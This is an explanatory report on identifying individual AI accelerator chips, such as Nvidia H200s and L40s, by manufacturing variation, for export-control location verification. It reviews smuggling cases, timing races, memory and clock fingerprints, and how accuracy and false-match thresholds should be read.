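# Identifying individual AI chips by their manufacturing differences: fingerprints, min-entropy and location verification

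## Why a chip's identity matters for tracking it

Chip fingerprinting identifies an individual chip by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same design. The chips here are AI accelerators, processors built for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs for data centres, such as the H100, the H200 and the newer B200. Two H200s running the same program differ slightly in how long they take and how much power they draw. A program that measures such differences closely enough could tell the two chips apart without reading a label or serial number.

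Interest in identifying individual AI chips comes largely from export control. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and it widened the restrictions a year later. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules and can refuse an export licence. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

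### How chips go missing

Chip designers often do not sell directly to the people who use their chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who described a supply chain that can run from the designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Each sale gives someone a chance to divert the chips. Most of these chips also come from factories outside the United States, which makes it harder for American law enforcement to notice a diversion or step in.

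Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nobody has counted the chips, so any such figure is uncertain. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI started from indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for allegations that may be false and for smuggling that nobody noticed. Its central estimate for the two years was 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. The range is wide in large part because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered; Epoch AI allowed for anything between 10 and 80 per cent. "Hundreds of thousands" is about as exact an estimate as the evidence supports.

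The documented cases are much smaller in total and vary widely. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the non-profit C4ADS, used trade data to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Kondi also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips within larger contracts in about half a year. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 press release from the US Department of Justice, describes a much larger case, though it contains allegations only. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers using false papers that named it as the end user, and that shippers then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and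 sent them on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

When the server manufacturer wanted to audit the equipment, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, with the real servers already in China, two men allegedly loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and stuck them on the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work.

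Other smugglers have used simpler versions of the trick. In written testimony to a US House committee, the policy analyst Gregory C. Allen quoted a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already diverted and attached the copies to other servers when an inspection was due. Relabelling can also hide a chip's origin. *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary of another prosecution, describes a network that allegedly put a made-up brand name on Nvidia chips and declared them as generic computer parts.

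An investigator who only counts chips can't tell which ones are missing, or whether a rack shown at one site was moved and shown again at the next. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites came to the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of roughly 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, but to work out which chips are missing, an investigator would have to be able to tell individual chips apart.

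### Pings, decoys and keys

Sending people to inspect hardware is slow, and as the dummy servers suggest, people can be fooled. The leading remote method is ping-based location verification. Trusted servers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be, and combining results from several servers confines it to a region. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne worked out the idea for AI accelerators in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They expected a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, which is far coarser than satellite positioning but often good enough to tell whether a chip is in a forbidden country. The method is also harder to fool than GPS, whose readings can be faked with about $200 of equipment. The Chip Security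 Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips that go abroad. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run Nvidia's monitoring tool.

The timing, however, measures the distance to whatever machine sent the reply. Suppose a company registers a chip at a data centre in a permitted country, ships that chip to China, and leaves a decoy machine in the rack to reply under the chip's name. The replies come back promptly, so the servers place the chip where the company said it would be, and no improvement in the timing will expose the decoy. A decoy has to be a live machine that can produce the replies the servers expect from the missing chip, so dummy servers like those in the warehouse, which do not run, could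 not serve as decoys.

At present, a device key guards against a decoy answering in place of the real chip. The key is a secret number stored inside the chip, which uses it to sign each reply. By checking the signature, a server can confirm that the reply came from a machine holding the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. A smuggler has that access, and a decoy with a copy of the key would pass every check that the real chip passes.

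Tee and Happel therefore propose to recognise the chip by its physical behaviour, and they tested a first version on 24 rented H200s. A secret number would work equally well in any machine, but nobody can order a second chip with the same microscopic irregularities as the first. A cheat would instead have to imitate the chip's behaviour in software without a detectable delay. Tee and Happel do not claim to have ruled this out. They say the whole scheme depends on doing so, and expect it to take several rounds of attack and repair.

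### The basic terms, with three chips

An Nvidia GPU contains many copies of one computing block, the streaming multiprocessor (SM). An H200 has 132 of them in use. The copies all follow the same design, but no factory makes two transistors exactly alike, and engineers call these small random differences process variation. A fingerprint is a set of measurements meant to be stable for each chip and different from every other chip's. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or procedure whose response to a challenge (an input the examiner chooses) depends on the chip's process variation. These responses can serve as a fingerprint.

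A toy example shows how the remaining terms relate to each other. A program times the same short task on three SMs of each of three chips, A, B and C. The times are invented and given in billionths of a second.

| Chip | First SM | Second SM | Third SM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| B | 25 | 20 | 23 |
| C | 21 | 24 | 23 |

Taking and storing these measurements is enrolment (Tee and Happel call it registration). It should ideally happen before the chip is sold, while the manufacturer still knows for certain which chip is which.

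Months later an operator presents a chip as A, and the program measures 20, 25 and 21. The examiner adds up the differences from A's record at the three SMs and gets a distance of 1. If the examiner accepts any distance up to 2, the chip passes. This is verification, which tests one claim with one comparison. In identification, the chip arrives without a name, so the examiner compares it with the record of every enrolled chip. Here the distances would be 1 from A, 12 from B and 4 from C, and the examiner would conclude that the chip is A.

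Measurements vary, so either procedure can fail. Suppose chip A is running hot one day and measures 22, 25 and 22. Its distance from its own record is now 4, so the examiner wrongly rejects it (a false rejection). The closest record is C's, at a distance of 3, so identifying the chip by its closest record would name the wrong one. On another day, someone presents C as A, and it happens to measure 21, 24 and 22. Its distance from A's record is 2, so the examiner wrongly accepts it (a false match).

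Changing the limit does not solve the problem. With a limit of 4, the examiner would have accepted A on its hot day, but would also accept C as A on most days, because the two chips' enrolled records are only 3 apart. B is different enough from both to cause no difficulty at either limit. How well a fingerprint works therefore depends on how much each chip's readings vary from its own record and how close the most similar chips are to each other. We can learn very little from three chips about how close the closest pair would be among several hundred thousand.

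### Three tracking tasks

Using fingerprints for export control requires a list to compare them with. Brass and Aarne suggest combining location checks with a central chip registry, which might hold a unique identifier for each chip, the company that bought it, and the place or country where it runs. They compare this kind of check to mobile networks looking up a phone's identity number in a register of stolen handsets. Each registry entry would also include the chip's fingerprint. An investigator could then use the fingerprint for three tasks, which have very different requirements.

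**Confirming a claimed chip**, or verification, means checking whether a chip is the one in the registry entry the operator names. Examiners face this task in the decoy problem and when they inspect a server with a suspicious sticker. Even a mediocre fingerprint is of some use here, because if one wrong chip in a hundred would pass, the check still catches 99 out of 100 decoys picked at random. But a smuggler who owns a few thousand H200s can measure them all, ship A to China and leave behind the chip that looks most like it, which is C in the example.

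**Tracing a recovered chip to its buyer.** Authorities may recover a chip, perhaps at a port, whose markings someone has removed or replaced, and want to know who first bought it. An intact device key could tell them. If the key is gone or no longer trustworthy, they must compare the chip's fingerprint with that of every chip in the registry. Even a registry of only 450,000 chips, about as many as smugglers took into China in two years on the estimate that Tavenner cites, would require that many comparisons, each with a small chance of a false match that would point investigators at an innocent company. The chip must also still work, since the fingerprinting program has to run on it, and someone must have enrolled it before it was sold. The first buyer's name could be far more valuable than the chip itself, because it gives investigators a place to start looking for a smuggling ring. Feldgoise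 told Tavenner that enforcement cannot stop all smuggling and broadly aims to detect and disrupt the large rings.

**Checking that no two registry entries are the same chip.** A cloud company could register 1,000 chips, sell half of them into China, and have each remaining chip reply for two entries. Every reply would come from a genuine Nvidia chip in the right building. The copied serial numbers in Allen's testimony are the same fraud carried out in paperwork. If the manufacturer had enrolled all 1,000 chips before sale, plain verification would uncover the fraud, because half of the replies would not match their entries. Comparing entries with each other matters for the many chips that left the factory before anyone took their fingerprints. Even without an original record, an examiner can measure the chip behind every entry and look for two that are suspiciously alike.

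This last task needs by far the most comparisons, because every entry must be compared with every other. For n entries there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for the three chips above, 499,500 for the cloud company's 1,000 entries, and about 101 billion for 450,000 entries. With that many comparisons, even a fingerprint that almost never confuses two chips in a single comparison could still flag many honest owners for investigation.

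## How differences between identical chips become a fingerprint

A fingerprinting program can detect a chip's physical differences only indirectly, by running work on the chip and recording measurements such as how long each part took, which part finished first or which stored bits changed. A physical difference is useful only if it changes one of these measurements enough to be distinguished from noise. Identifying the chip then requires a rule for deciding when two sets of measurements are close enough to have come from the same chip.

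### Where the differences come from

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage on its gate rises above a threshold. The threshold depends, among other things, on how many impurity atoms happen to lie in a tiny region of silicon, so it varies from one transistor to the next. A lower threshold makes a transistor switch faster but leak more current when it is off. The same manufacturing variation can therefore affect both timing and power draw.

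Much of this variation averages out before a program can measure it. A signal passes through many transistors in a row, and the slow ones partly cancel the fast ones. If 100 steps each vary independently by 5 per cent, their total varies by about 0.5 per cent, because relative random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. But some variation is not independent, because factory conditions drift across a wafer (the disc of silicon that the maker cuts into chips), which can make a whole region of a chip faster or slower.

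The layout of the computing blocks can matter more than either effect. In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) timed reads from the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the SMs on a chip share. Their program let only one SM read at a time, so no other traffic interfered. On the L40, a data-centre GPU, a read took between 222 and 339 clock cycles, depending on which SM made it and which part of the cache held the data. Repeated readings typically varied by less than a hundredth of a cycle.

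Much of that spread comes from distance, since a signal takes longer to cross a larger part of the chip. This part of the spread would be nearly the same on every L40 if they all had the same working SMs. But the working SMs can differ, because large chips are often made with faulty blocks, which the maker disables before selling the chip with a fixed number of working ones. The L40 has 142 of its 144 SMs in use. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the counts for two other Nvidia chips as 132 of 144 on the H100 and 108 of 128 on the A100.

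Suppose a chip design has five blocks in a row, which take 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 nanoseconds to reach the cache. The maker disables a faulty second block on one chip and a faulty fourth block on another, and software numbers the remaining blocks in order. The first chip's times are then 10, 30, 40 and 50, and the second's are 10, 20, 30 and 50, even if every working transistor is identical. Two chips with the same faulty block would have the same times.

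Alpay and Başaran measured two L40s. The average read time differed by only 0.28 cycles, but when they compared the chips SM by SM, the differences had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles and reached 37.7. A classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into groups) told the two chips apart every time. Alpay and Başaran think the most likely cause is process variation combined with each chip's pattern of disabled SMs. Their data suggest that the pattern explains most of the difference. The SMs of one L40 come in matching pairs, one in each half of the chip, and the SMs in a pair differed by about one cycle on average. If random variation between transistors changes a read time by only about a cycle, it is unlikely to explain differences of twelve. This matters because the number of possible patterns is limited, so different chips could share one, and a sample of two chips can't show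 how often that happens.

Memory cells vary too. A GPU's main memory is DRAM, which holds each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell many times a second. Some cells leak faster than others, and if the refresh comes late, the same cells tend to lose their bits first. Caches use SRAM, in which a small loop of transistors settles into one of two stable states. Slight mismatches within the loop bias many cells toward one state or the other, so each of them starts in the same state nearly every time the power comes on.

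### What moves with the chip and what stays behind

Other differences come from where the chip is installed. A chip at the warm end of a server's airflow runs hotter, which increases leakage and can force the chip to lower its clock speed. The voltage regulators on the circuit board also vary slightly, and the slot affects how quickly data reach the chip from the rest of the server. Together these differences make up installation variation, and a program that measures time or power will usually pick up some of it along with process variation.

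When a chip is moved to another server, it keeps its process variation, but its installation variation changes. Suppose a chip's readings normally stay within a distance of 2 from its record, and after a move the distance jumps to 7. The examiner can see that something has changed, but can't tell whether the chip was moved or a different chip was put in the old slot. A fingerprint with a large installation part is therefore good for detecting a move but poor for recognising the chip afterwards. It is nearly useless for tracing a recovered chip to its buyer, because the chip is no longer in the server where it was enrolled. Even detecting a move has limited value, since honest operators also move chips when they repair or rearrange servers.

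Swapping parts between machines is the cleanest way to separate the two kinds of variation. Alpay and Başaran's L40s sat in different servers with different driver software, so their perfect score does not by itself prove that the difference lies in the silicon. Some indirect evidence suggests that it does. The average read time of each SM barely changed during an hour at full load, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports similarly steady timing maps on two newer Blackwell chips, although these were different products.

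### Races between computing blocks

The best-documented way to read such differences comes from research on web privacy. In *DrawnApart*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues investigated whether a website could recognise a visitor's computer by its graphics processor (GPU), even among computers with identical parts and software. A web page cannot choose a computing block directly, but it can ask the GPU to draw several points at once, and the graphics software tends to assign the points to blocks in a predictable way.

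The page gives one point a heavy calculation and all the others a trivial one. The drawing finishes only when the slowest block does, so the total time mostly reflects the speed of the block with the heavy calculation. The page then moves the heavy calculation to another point and times the drawing again, producing a list of times called a trace. Laor and colleagues borrowed the idea from a type of PUF in which a signal races along two nominally identical paths and the winner depends on tiny differences in delay.

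In the laboratory they tested 88 devices in nine groups, each of the same or nearly the same model. A classifier studied traces from every device in a group and then had to say which device had produced a new trace. These are the results for the desktop computers, using the best of up to three ways of measuring time:

| Graphics processor | Devices | Random guess (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
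| Intel HD Graphics 2500 | 10 | 10.0 | 93.0 |
| Intel HD Graphics 4600 | 23 | 4.3 | 63.7 |
| Intel UHD Graphics 630 | 15 | 6.7 | 55.5 |
| Nvidia GTX 1650 | 10 | 10.0 | 95.8 |
| Apple M1 | 4 | 25.0 | 73.1 |

Four groups of six or eight Samsung phones gave between 36.7 and 92.7 per cent. On the same ten machines with Intel HD Graphics 2500, one timer gave 93.0 per cent and another gave 36.3 per cent, so a poor result may only mean that the measurement was poor.

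The team also ran the swap test on two desktops. After they swapped the hard drives, the classifier still identified both machines correctly. When they swapped the processors, which contained the graphics units, the classifier's labels moved with the processors. This suggests that, in those two machines at least, the fingerprint came mostly from the chip.

Outside the laboratory, the method did much worse. Volunteers installed a browser extension that collected 370,392 fingerprints from 2,550 devices over several months of 2021. In the most realistic test, the program had one earlier collection of seven traces from each device and identified the right device 5.4 per cent of the time. With ten earlier collections, it reached 9.2 per cent. A random guess would have been right 0.05 per cent of the time, so the traces carry some information, but far too little to identify a device on their own.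 The task was in one respect easier than telling identical chips apart, because the volunteers' devices had 1,605 different GPU configurations. Laor and colleagues use the traces to supplement other clues about a browser. Adding them to an existing tracking program raised the typical time that a website visited weekly could track a browser from 17.5 to 28 days.

Newer browser software lets a page run general calculations on the GPU, which makes a more direct race possible. In *Poster*, Laor and Oren (2025) introduced LockedApart, a method in which many threads (separate strands of one program) compete for a lock that only one of them can hold at a time. The program records the order in which threads get the lock. This order is the fingerprint, so the method doesn't need a timer.

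On six identical computers with GTX 1650 GPUs, LockedApart was 16 times as fast as DrawnApart and, in the Chrome browser, 1.5 times as accurate. On four identical Samsung phones it was 310 times as fast and 1.8 times as accurate. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, DrawnApart's accuracy in Laor and Oren's Chrome test on the six computers was at most 67 per cent, although it had reached 95.8 per cent with the same GPU model in the earlier laboratory test. Accuracy depends on the machines, browser and timer as well as the method.

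*Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) replaces the lock with a counter, in a method called AtomicIncrement. Each thread reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The hardware does both in a single "atomic" operation, so no two threads can read the same number. Suppose the counter starts at 0 and four threads race. If the third thread arrives first, followed by the first, the fourth and the second, then threads 1 to 4 read 1, 3, 0 and 2. On another chip, a slightly different order might give 0, 3, 1 and 2. A single race gives little information and is noisy, but a program can run thousands of races.

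Hohentanner and colleagues' classifier picked the right device from a pool of 500 in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent for random guessing. They also analysed more than two million fingerprints and found that accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions. These results are much stronger than those DrawnApart achieved outside the laboratory, though the two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Five hundred chips of one model could be harder to tell apart than a mixed pool, so the 70 per cent figure cannot be assumed to hold for a data centre full of H200s.

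The scheme Tee and Happel tested on H200s refines AtomicIncrement. It lets only one thread in each SM take part at a time and uses a number supplied by the examiner to choose the thread and a short delay, so each number produces a different race. Tee and Happel say they arrived at it by trial and error, because Nvidia does not publish enough about its chips to explain the results from first principles. Laor and colleagues also leave the physical causes open. A race probably depends on the distance between each SM and the counter, the pattern of disabled SMs, transistor speed and how the chip schedules its work, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

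### Reading memory cells

One way to read a fingerprint from memory is to write a known pattern into it, disturb the cells and list the bits that change. In DRAM, the examiner can disturb the cells by delaying a refresh or, as in the FP-Rowhammer method, by reading neighbouring rows repeatedly until some cells lose their charge. With SRAM, the examiner records the state of the cells when the power comes on, without writing a pattern first. This is hard on a finished product because software usually gets access only after the system has overwritten the initial values.

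Flash memory, used in memory cards and solid-state drives, can also be fingerprinted. The examiner interrupts the writing of a page and checks which bits have already changed. *A methodology to identify identical single-board computers based on hardware behavior fingerprinting* (Sánchez Sánchez, Jorquera Valero and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2012 experiment of this kind by Wang and colleagues on 24 flash chips. The estimated chance of a false match was about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸¹⁵.

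A false-match rate that small must come from a mathematical model of how the differences are distributed, extended far beyond the observed data. Twenty-four chips make 276 pairs, and if none of them match, the data alone can show only that false matches are probably rarer than about one in a hundred. The experiment does support the claim that memory cells can separate a small group of chips by a very wide margin. AI accelerators do not keep their working data in flash, so this method would not run on an H200, but the result is a reason to try DRAM.

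### Clocks and power

A processor raises its voltage and clock frequency under load, then lowers them when it gets too hot or runs out of work. How quickly the frequency changes and where it settles depend partly on how much current the processor's transistors leak and how fast they switch. In *CPU-Auth*, Swift (2024) tried to use this behaviour as a fingerprint for ordinary computers and phones.

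A web page alternates between a heavy calculation and rest, which forces the processor to change speed repeatedly. Meanwhile, the page repeatedly times a small fixed task of 1,000 calls to a random-number generator, which took roughly ten milliseconds in early tests. The task finishes sooner when the processor's frequency is high, so the page can use the run times to track changes in speed without access to the processor's power or frequency readings.

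Swift collected over 50,000 traces, but only 225 devices produced the two or more traces needed for a comparison. The task was to classify whether a pair of traces came from the same device. Half the pairs did, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The best of three neural networks reached 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent for a simple distance measure with a threshold.

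The 95 per cent accuracy is probably based on very few comparisons. The test set had 9,448 pairs, half of them matching. The network recognised every matching pair, and 90 per cent of the pairs it labelled "same device" did match. On a set split equally, those results would give an accuracy of 94.4 per cent, not 95. All three reported figures exactly fit 38 correct answers out of 40, and the figures for the other two networks also fit 40 pairs. Swift used batches of 64, which would leave 40 pairs in the last batch, so the published scores appear to describe only that batch. A score of 38 out of 40 would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 83 and 99 per cent.

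A more basic reason for caution is that Swift did not restrict the comparison to devices of the same model, and a phone and a gaming computer are easy to tell apart by speed alone. Swift leaves identical models to future work. Even if the method could tell those apart, the fingerprint would probably include a lot of variation between installations, because cooling strongly affects when a processor slows down.

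A quartz crystal sets the pace of a computer's clock, and no two crystals run at exactly the same rate. In a machine with two crystals, a program can count the ticks of one against the other to measure how far they drift apart. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues report that Salo did this on 38 computers in 2007 and could tell apart 98.7 per cent of the 703 possible pairs.

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues tested 25 Raspberry Pis, which are small single-board computers, 15 of one model and 10 of another. These boards usually have one main crystal, from which separate circuits derive the CPU and GPU clocks, so the researchers compared the two processors' cycle counts while each ran short tasks. On average, their classifier assigned 91.9 per cent of a device's samples to the right device. They counted a device as identified if more than half of its samples were assigned to it, and all 25 met that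 threshold. Pooling many noisy readings works well if the errors are spread over many wrong devices, but it fails if most of them point to the same wrong device.

The crystal is normally a separate part on the circuit board, so it identifies the board rather than the AI chip. If someone moves the GPU to a new board, the crystal stays behind. Clock methods also depend on a precise timer. An older method had worked well on the web in its creators' own tests, but when Laor and colleagues tried it on 23 identical desktops, it did no better than guessing. Browser makers had made timers much coarser in the meantime for security reasons. A program that runs directly on a server does not face the browser's limits.

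### Why arithmetic does not identify a chip

Digital circuits are built so that differences in speed and power between chips do not change the results of their calculations. They treat every signal as a 0 or a 1, so a slightly slow transistor still delivers the right bit as long as it settles before the next clock tick.

To test this on language models, Cankaya ran the same model on the same text several times and compared the numbers behind its choice of each word. The results were almost always identical to the last bit, as long as the GPU model, the software versions, the number format, the way the work was divided among GPUs, and the number of texts the GPU processed at once all stayed the same. They were also identical on different A100 cards from two cloud companies, although one card sat in an ordinary expansion slot and the other on a special server board. Process variation and installation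 variation had therefore not affected the numbers.

Results do change with the type of hardware, because of rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different GPU models, and different software on the same model, add long lists of numbers in different orders.

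*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum whose exact value is 1, which an A100 calculates as about 0.99999994 and an H100 as about 0.99999905. In a large model, these errors build up until some answers change. Wimbauer and colleagues could always tell whether a model was running on an H100, an A100 or an L4 from the text of its replies to their prompts alone, if the model always chose its most likely next word. When the model chose words partly at random, average accuracy fell to between 58 and 78 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They could also identify the software. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) reports accuracies of 83.9 to 100 per cent in telling hardware platforms apart with a related method.

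So arithmetic can reveal that a company is running an older or cheaper GPU than it claims, but not that it has replaced one H100 with another. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses rounding errors as a signature of the GPU model, and acknowledges that a cheater could pass the work to another GPU of the same model. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the results of several Nvidia GPUs bit for bit. Anyone can calculate such results without owning the chip, so they can't prove that a particular chip is present.

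The rule of identical results has an exception. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme had found in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* that results sometimes vary even on a single platform. In the cases Cankaya encountered, the cause was atomic addition, in which many threads add their partial results to one total in whatever order they arrive, so the rounding depends on that order. AtomicIncrement relies on the same kind of race but records the order itself. Cankaya saw the totals change from run to run but did not examine whether they also differ systematically from chip to chip. Programs that use atomic addition are now rare in AI software, so an examiner who wants a race will have to create one deliberately.

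### From readings to a verdict

The last step is to compare the new readings with the enrolled record. The earlier three-chip example did this by adding up the absolute differences, a measure called the L1 distance. Tee and Happel use the same measure for their H200 fingerprints.

Before calculating a distance, the examiner can normalise the readings, which means removing differences unrelated to a chip's identity. In the earlier example, chip A's hot-day reading of 22, 25 and 22 was closer to C's record (21, 24 and 23) than to its own (20, 24 and 21). If the examiner subtracts each list's average from its values, the hot-day reading becomes −1, 2 and −1. It is now 1.3 from A's record and 2.7 from C's, so the nearest match is correctly A.

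Normalising also loses useful information, because C really is slower than A overall and subtracting the averages removes that difference. The distance between the two records shrinks from 3 to 2. On the day C measured 21, 24 and 22, its original numbers were closer to its own record than to A's, but after normalising they are equally far from both. Whether to remove the average speed therefore depends on whether it varies more between chips or between a cool day and a hot one. Alpay and Başaran's classifier still separated their two L40s perfectly after they had subtracted each fingerprint's average.

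A plain distance gives every position the same weight, although some SMs may be much noisier than others. Many of the studies therefore train a program to find the useful positions. Laor and colleagues used a neural network that turns each trace into a shorter list of numbers, trained so that traces from the same device end up close together and traces from different devices end up far apart. Adding a new device then takes only a few traces and no retraining. But the network may learn features of the test set-up, such as the driver version or the server, and this is harder to notice than it would be with a simple distance between timings.

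To identify a chip, the examiner picks the nearest enrolled chip. The published accuracies for DrawnApart's laboratory groups and for the pool of 500 devices come from tests of this kind, in which the correct chip is always enrolled. In practice, a recovered chip may never have been enrolled. It would still have a nearest neighbour in the registry, and the examiner would name an innocent buyer. The nearest match should therefore count only if its distance is below a threshold, which verification also needs.

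Setting the threshold takes two kinds of test data. Suppose an examiner compares ten readings with the record of the right chip and gets distances of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7. Ten comparisons with the record of a wrong chip give 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 13. The two groups overlap between 3 and 7, so every threshold makes some mistakes:

| Largest distance accepted | False rejections out of 10 | False matches out of 10 |
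|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 |

An examiner who wants no false matches in this sample must reject half of the genuine readings. Only better measurements, which separate the two groups more clearly, can reduce both false matches and false rejections at once. Repeating the measurement often helps if the noise changes between runs.

Laor and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data when they used DrawnApart to catch criminals who log in with a stolen password and imitate the victim's browser. The program compares the trace with the typical trace for the graphics hardware and software that the browser reports. It scores similarity instead of distance, with 1 as a perfect match, so a higher threshold is stricter. At a threshold of 0.752, it caught 99 per cent of the imitations but accepted only 19.4 per cent of honest visits. At 0.857, it caught 99.9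 per cent of the imitations and accepted 9.0 per cent of honest visits.

Those figures concern the type of graphics system, and recognising an individual chip of a known type is harder. A website can also tolerate a high rate of false rejections, because a rejected honest visitor only has to type in a code from a phone. But an operator whose chip fails a location check may have to open the data centre to inspectors. At a company with 100,000 honest chips, a check that wrongly rejected even 1 per cent would flag about 1,000 in every round.

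## What tests on data-centre GPUs have shown

A score of 100 per cent in a fingerprinting test could mean that the program distinguished an H200 from a B200, which are different products, that it recognised one H200 among two dozen, or that it recognised one among several hundred thousand. Only the last would be enough to trace a recovered chip to its buyer. Distinguishing products would not even expose a decoy if the decoy was another H200.

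Researchers have told several Nvidia products apart and have recognised individual chips in two small groups of data-centre GPUs, one of 24 H200s and the other of two L40s. Nobody seems to have published a test on 100 or more data-centre GPUs of one model, or an attempt to recognise individual AMD accelerators or TPUs, Google's AI chips.

### Telling one product from another

A scheme for certifying rented cloud GPUs uses a timing map to check what kind of chip a customer has received. The customer runs a program that times each SM's reads from many regions of memory. Each read supplies the address of the next, so an SM cannot start a new read before the last one has finished. The program records the times in a table with a row for each SM and a column for each memory region, then condenses the table into a certificate that anyone can check without a GPU.

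The differences between SMs are easiest to measure when few warps (groups of 32 threads) are reading at once and there is little other traffic on the chip. On an RTX PRO 6000, a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the developers raised the number of warps reading at once from 8 to about 3,000. The effective time per read fell from 11.6 to 0.08 nanoseconds because so many reads overlapped.

The maps showed the general structure of three data-centre GPUs. The memory of the older V100 behaved as one unit, while the H200's cache had two halves. The B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and the map of the one B200 tested showed 74 working SMs on each. Reads that crossed from one piece to the other took 30 cycles longer.

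Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, found the same two-part structure in the H200 and the B200 while looking for ways to make programs run faster. But they measured a much larger penalty on the B200, where a cache read took about 364 cycles from the near half and 725 from the far half. The disagreement may arise because the chip alternates data between its halves in four-kilobyte blocks, so a probe that averages over larger regions would mix near and far reads and hide most of the gap. Fan and colleagues also found B200s whose halves had 70 and 78 working SMs, or 72 and 76, so a test that requires 74 in each half would reject genuine B200s.

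The certificate scheme's developers also say that their map identifies the individual chip. They report that the typical SM's timing drifted by only 0.09 cycles during a six-hour run at full load on an RTX 5090, a Blackwell GPU for desktop computers. In a separate test, a program sorted SMs by the chip they came from without error.

The sorting test used 358 lists of times, one for each SM on two chips. For each list, the program used the other 357 to predict which chip it came from. It used only the shape of each list, so it couldn't rely on one chip being faster overall. But one chip was an RTX 5090, with 170 SMs, and the other was an RTX PRO 6000, with 188 SMs and a larger cache. Two products with different layouts will produce lists of different shapes even if all chips of the same model are identical, so the test could have produced a perfect score without detecting any process variation.

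The test also compared only two chips, so the number 358 makes it look larger than it was. The low jitter shows that an SM's timing hardly changes from hour to hour, but a steady reading can't identify a chip if the same SM has the same timing on every RTX 5090. Alpay and Başaran compared an L40 with an RTX 5090 and called that kind of comparison easy, because the two products' average read times did not overlap.

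The scheme's developers acknowledge that their experiment separated two different Blackwell products, and they cite two earlier works for telling apart chips of one model. The results of those works, however, concern a different kind of fingerprinting. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) showed that a spy program sharing a GPU with other software can work out which website a user is visiting, when the user presses keys in a password box, and how a neural network is built. None of those attacks depends on which individual GPU is running the software.

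In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) ran a spy program on one GPU to watch the cache of another in the same server. The fingerprinting they describe identifies software rather than chips. Their classifier correctly picked which of six programs the other GPU was running in 99.91 per cent of 7,200 test samples. They got similar ranges when they repeated their basic timing measurements on other pairs of GPUs in the server. Those measurements only had to separate events hundreds of cycles apart, so they could easily have missed the small differences that would identify a chip, but they do not support the claim that such differences exist.

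### Two L40s

Better evidence for differences within one model comes from the two L40s that Alpay and Başaran told apart every time. The correlation between the two chips' timing maps was 0.63, where 1 would mean that the maps had the same pattern. They also trained a program to identify which SM it was running on from the timings alone. On the L40 that supplied its training data, the program named the right SM out of 142 in 99.2 per cent of cases. It was never right on the other L40, although a program trained on that chip's own timings was right in 98.6 per cent of cases.

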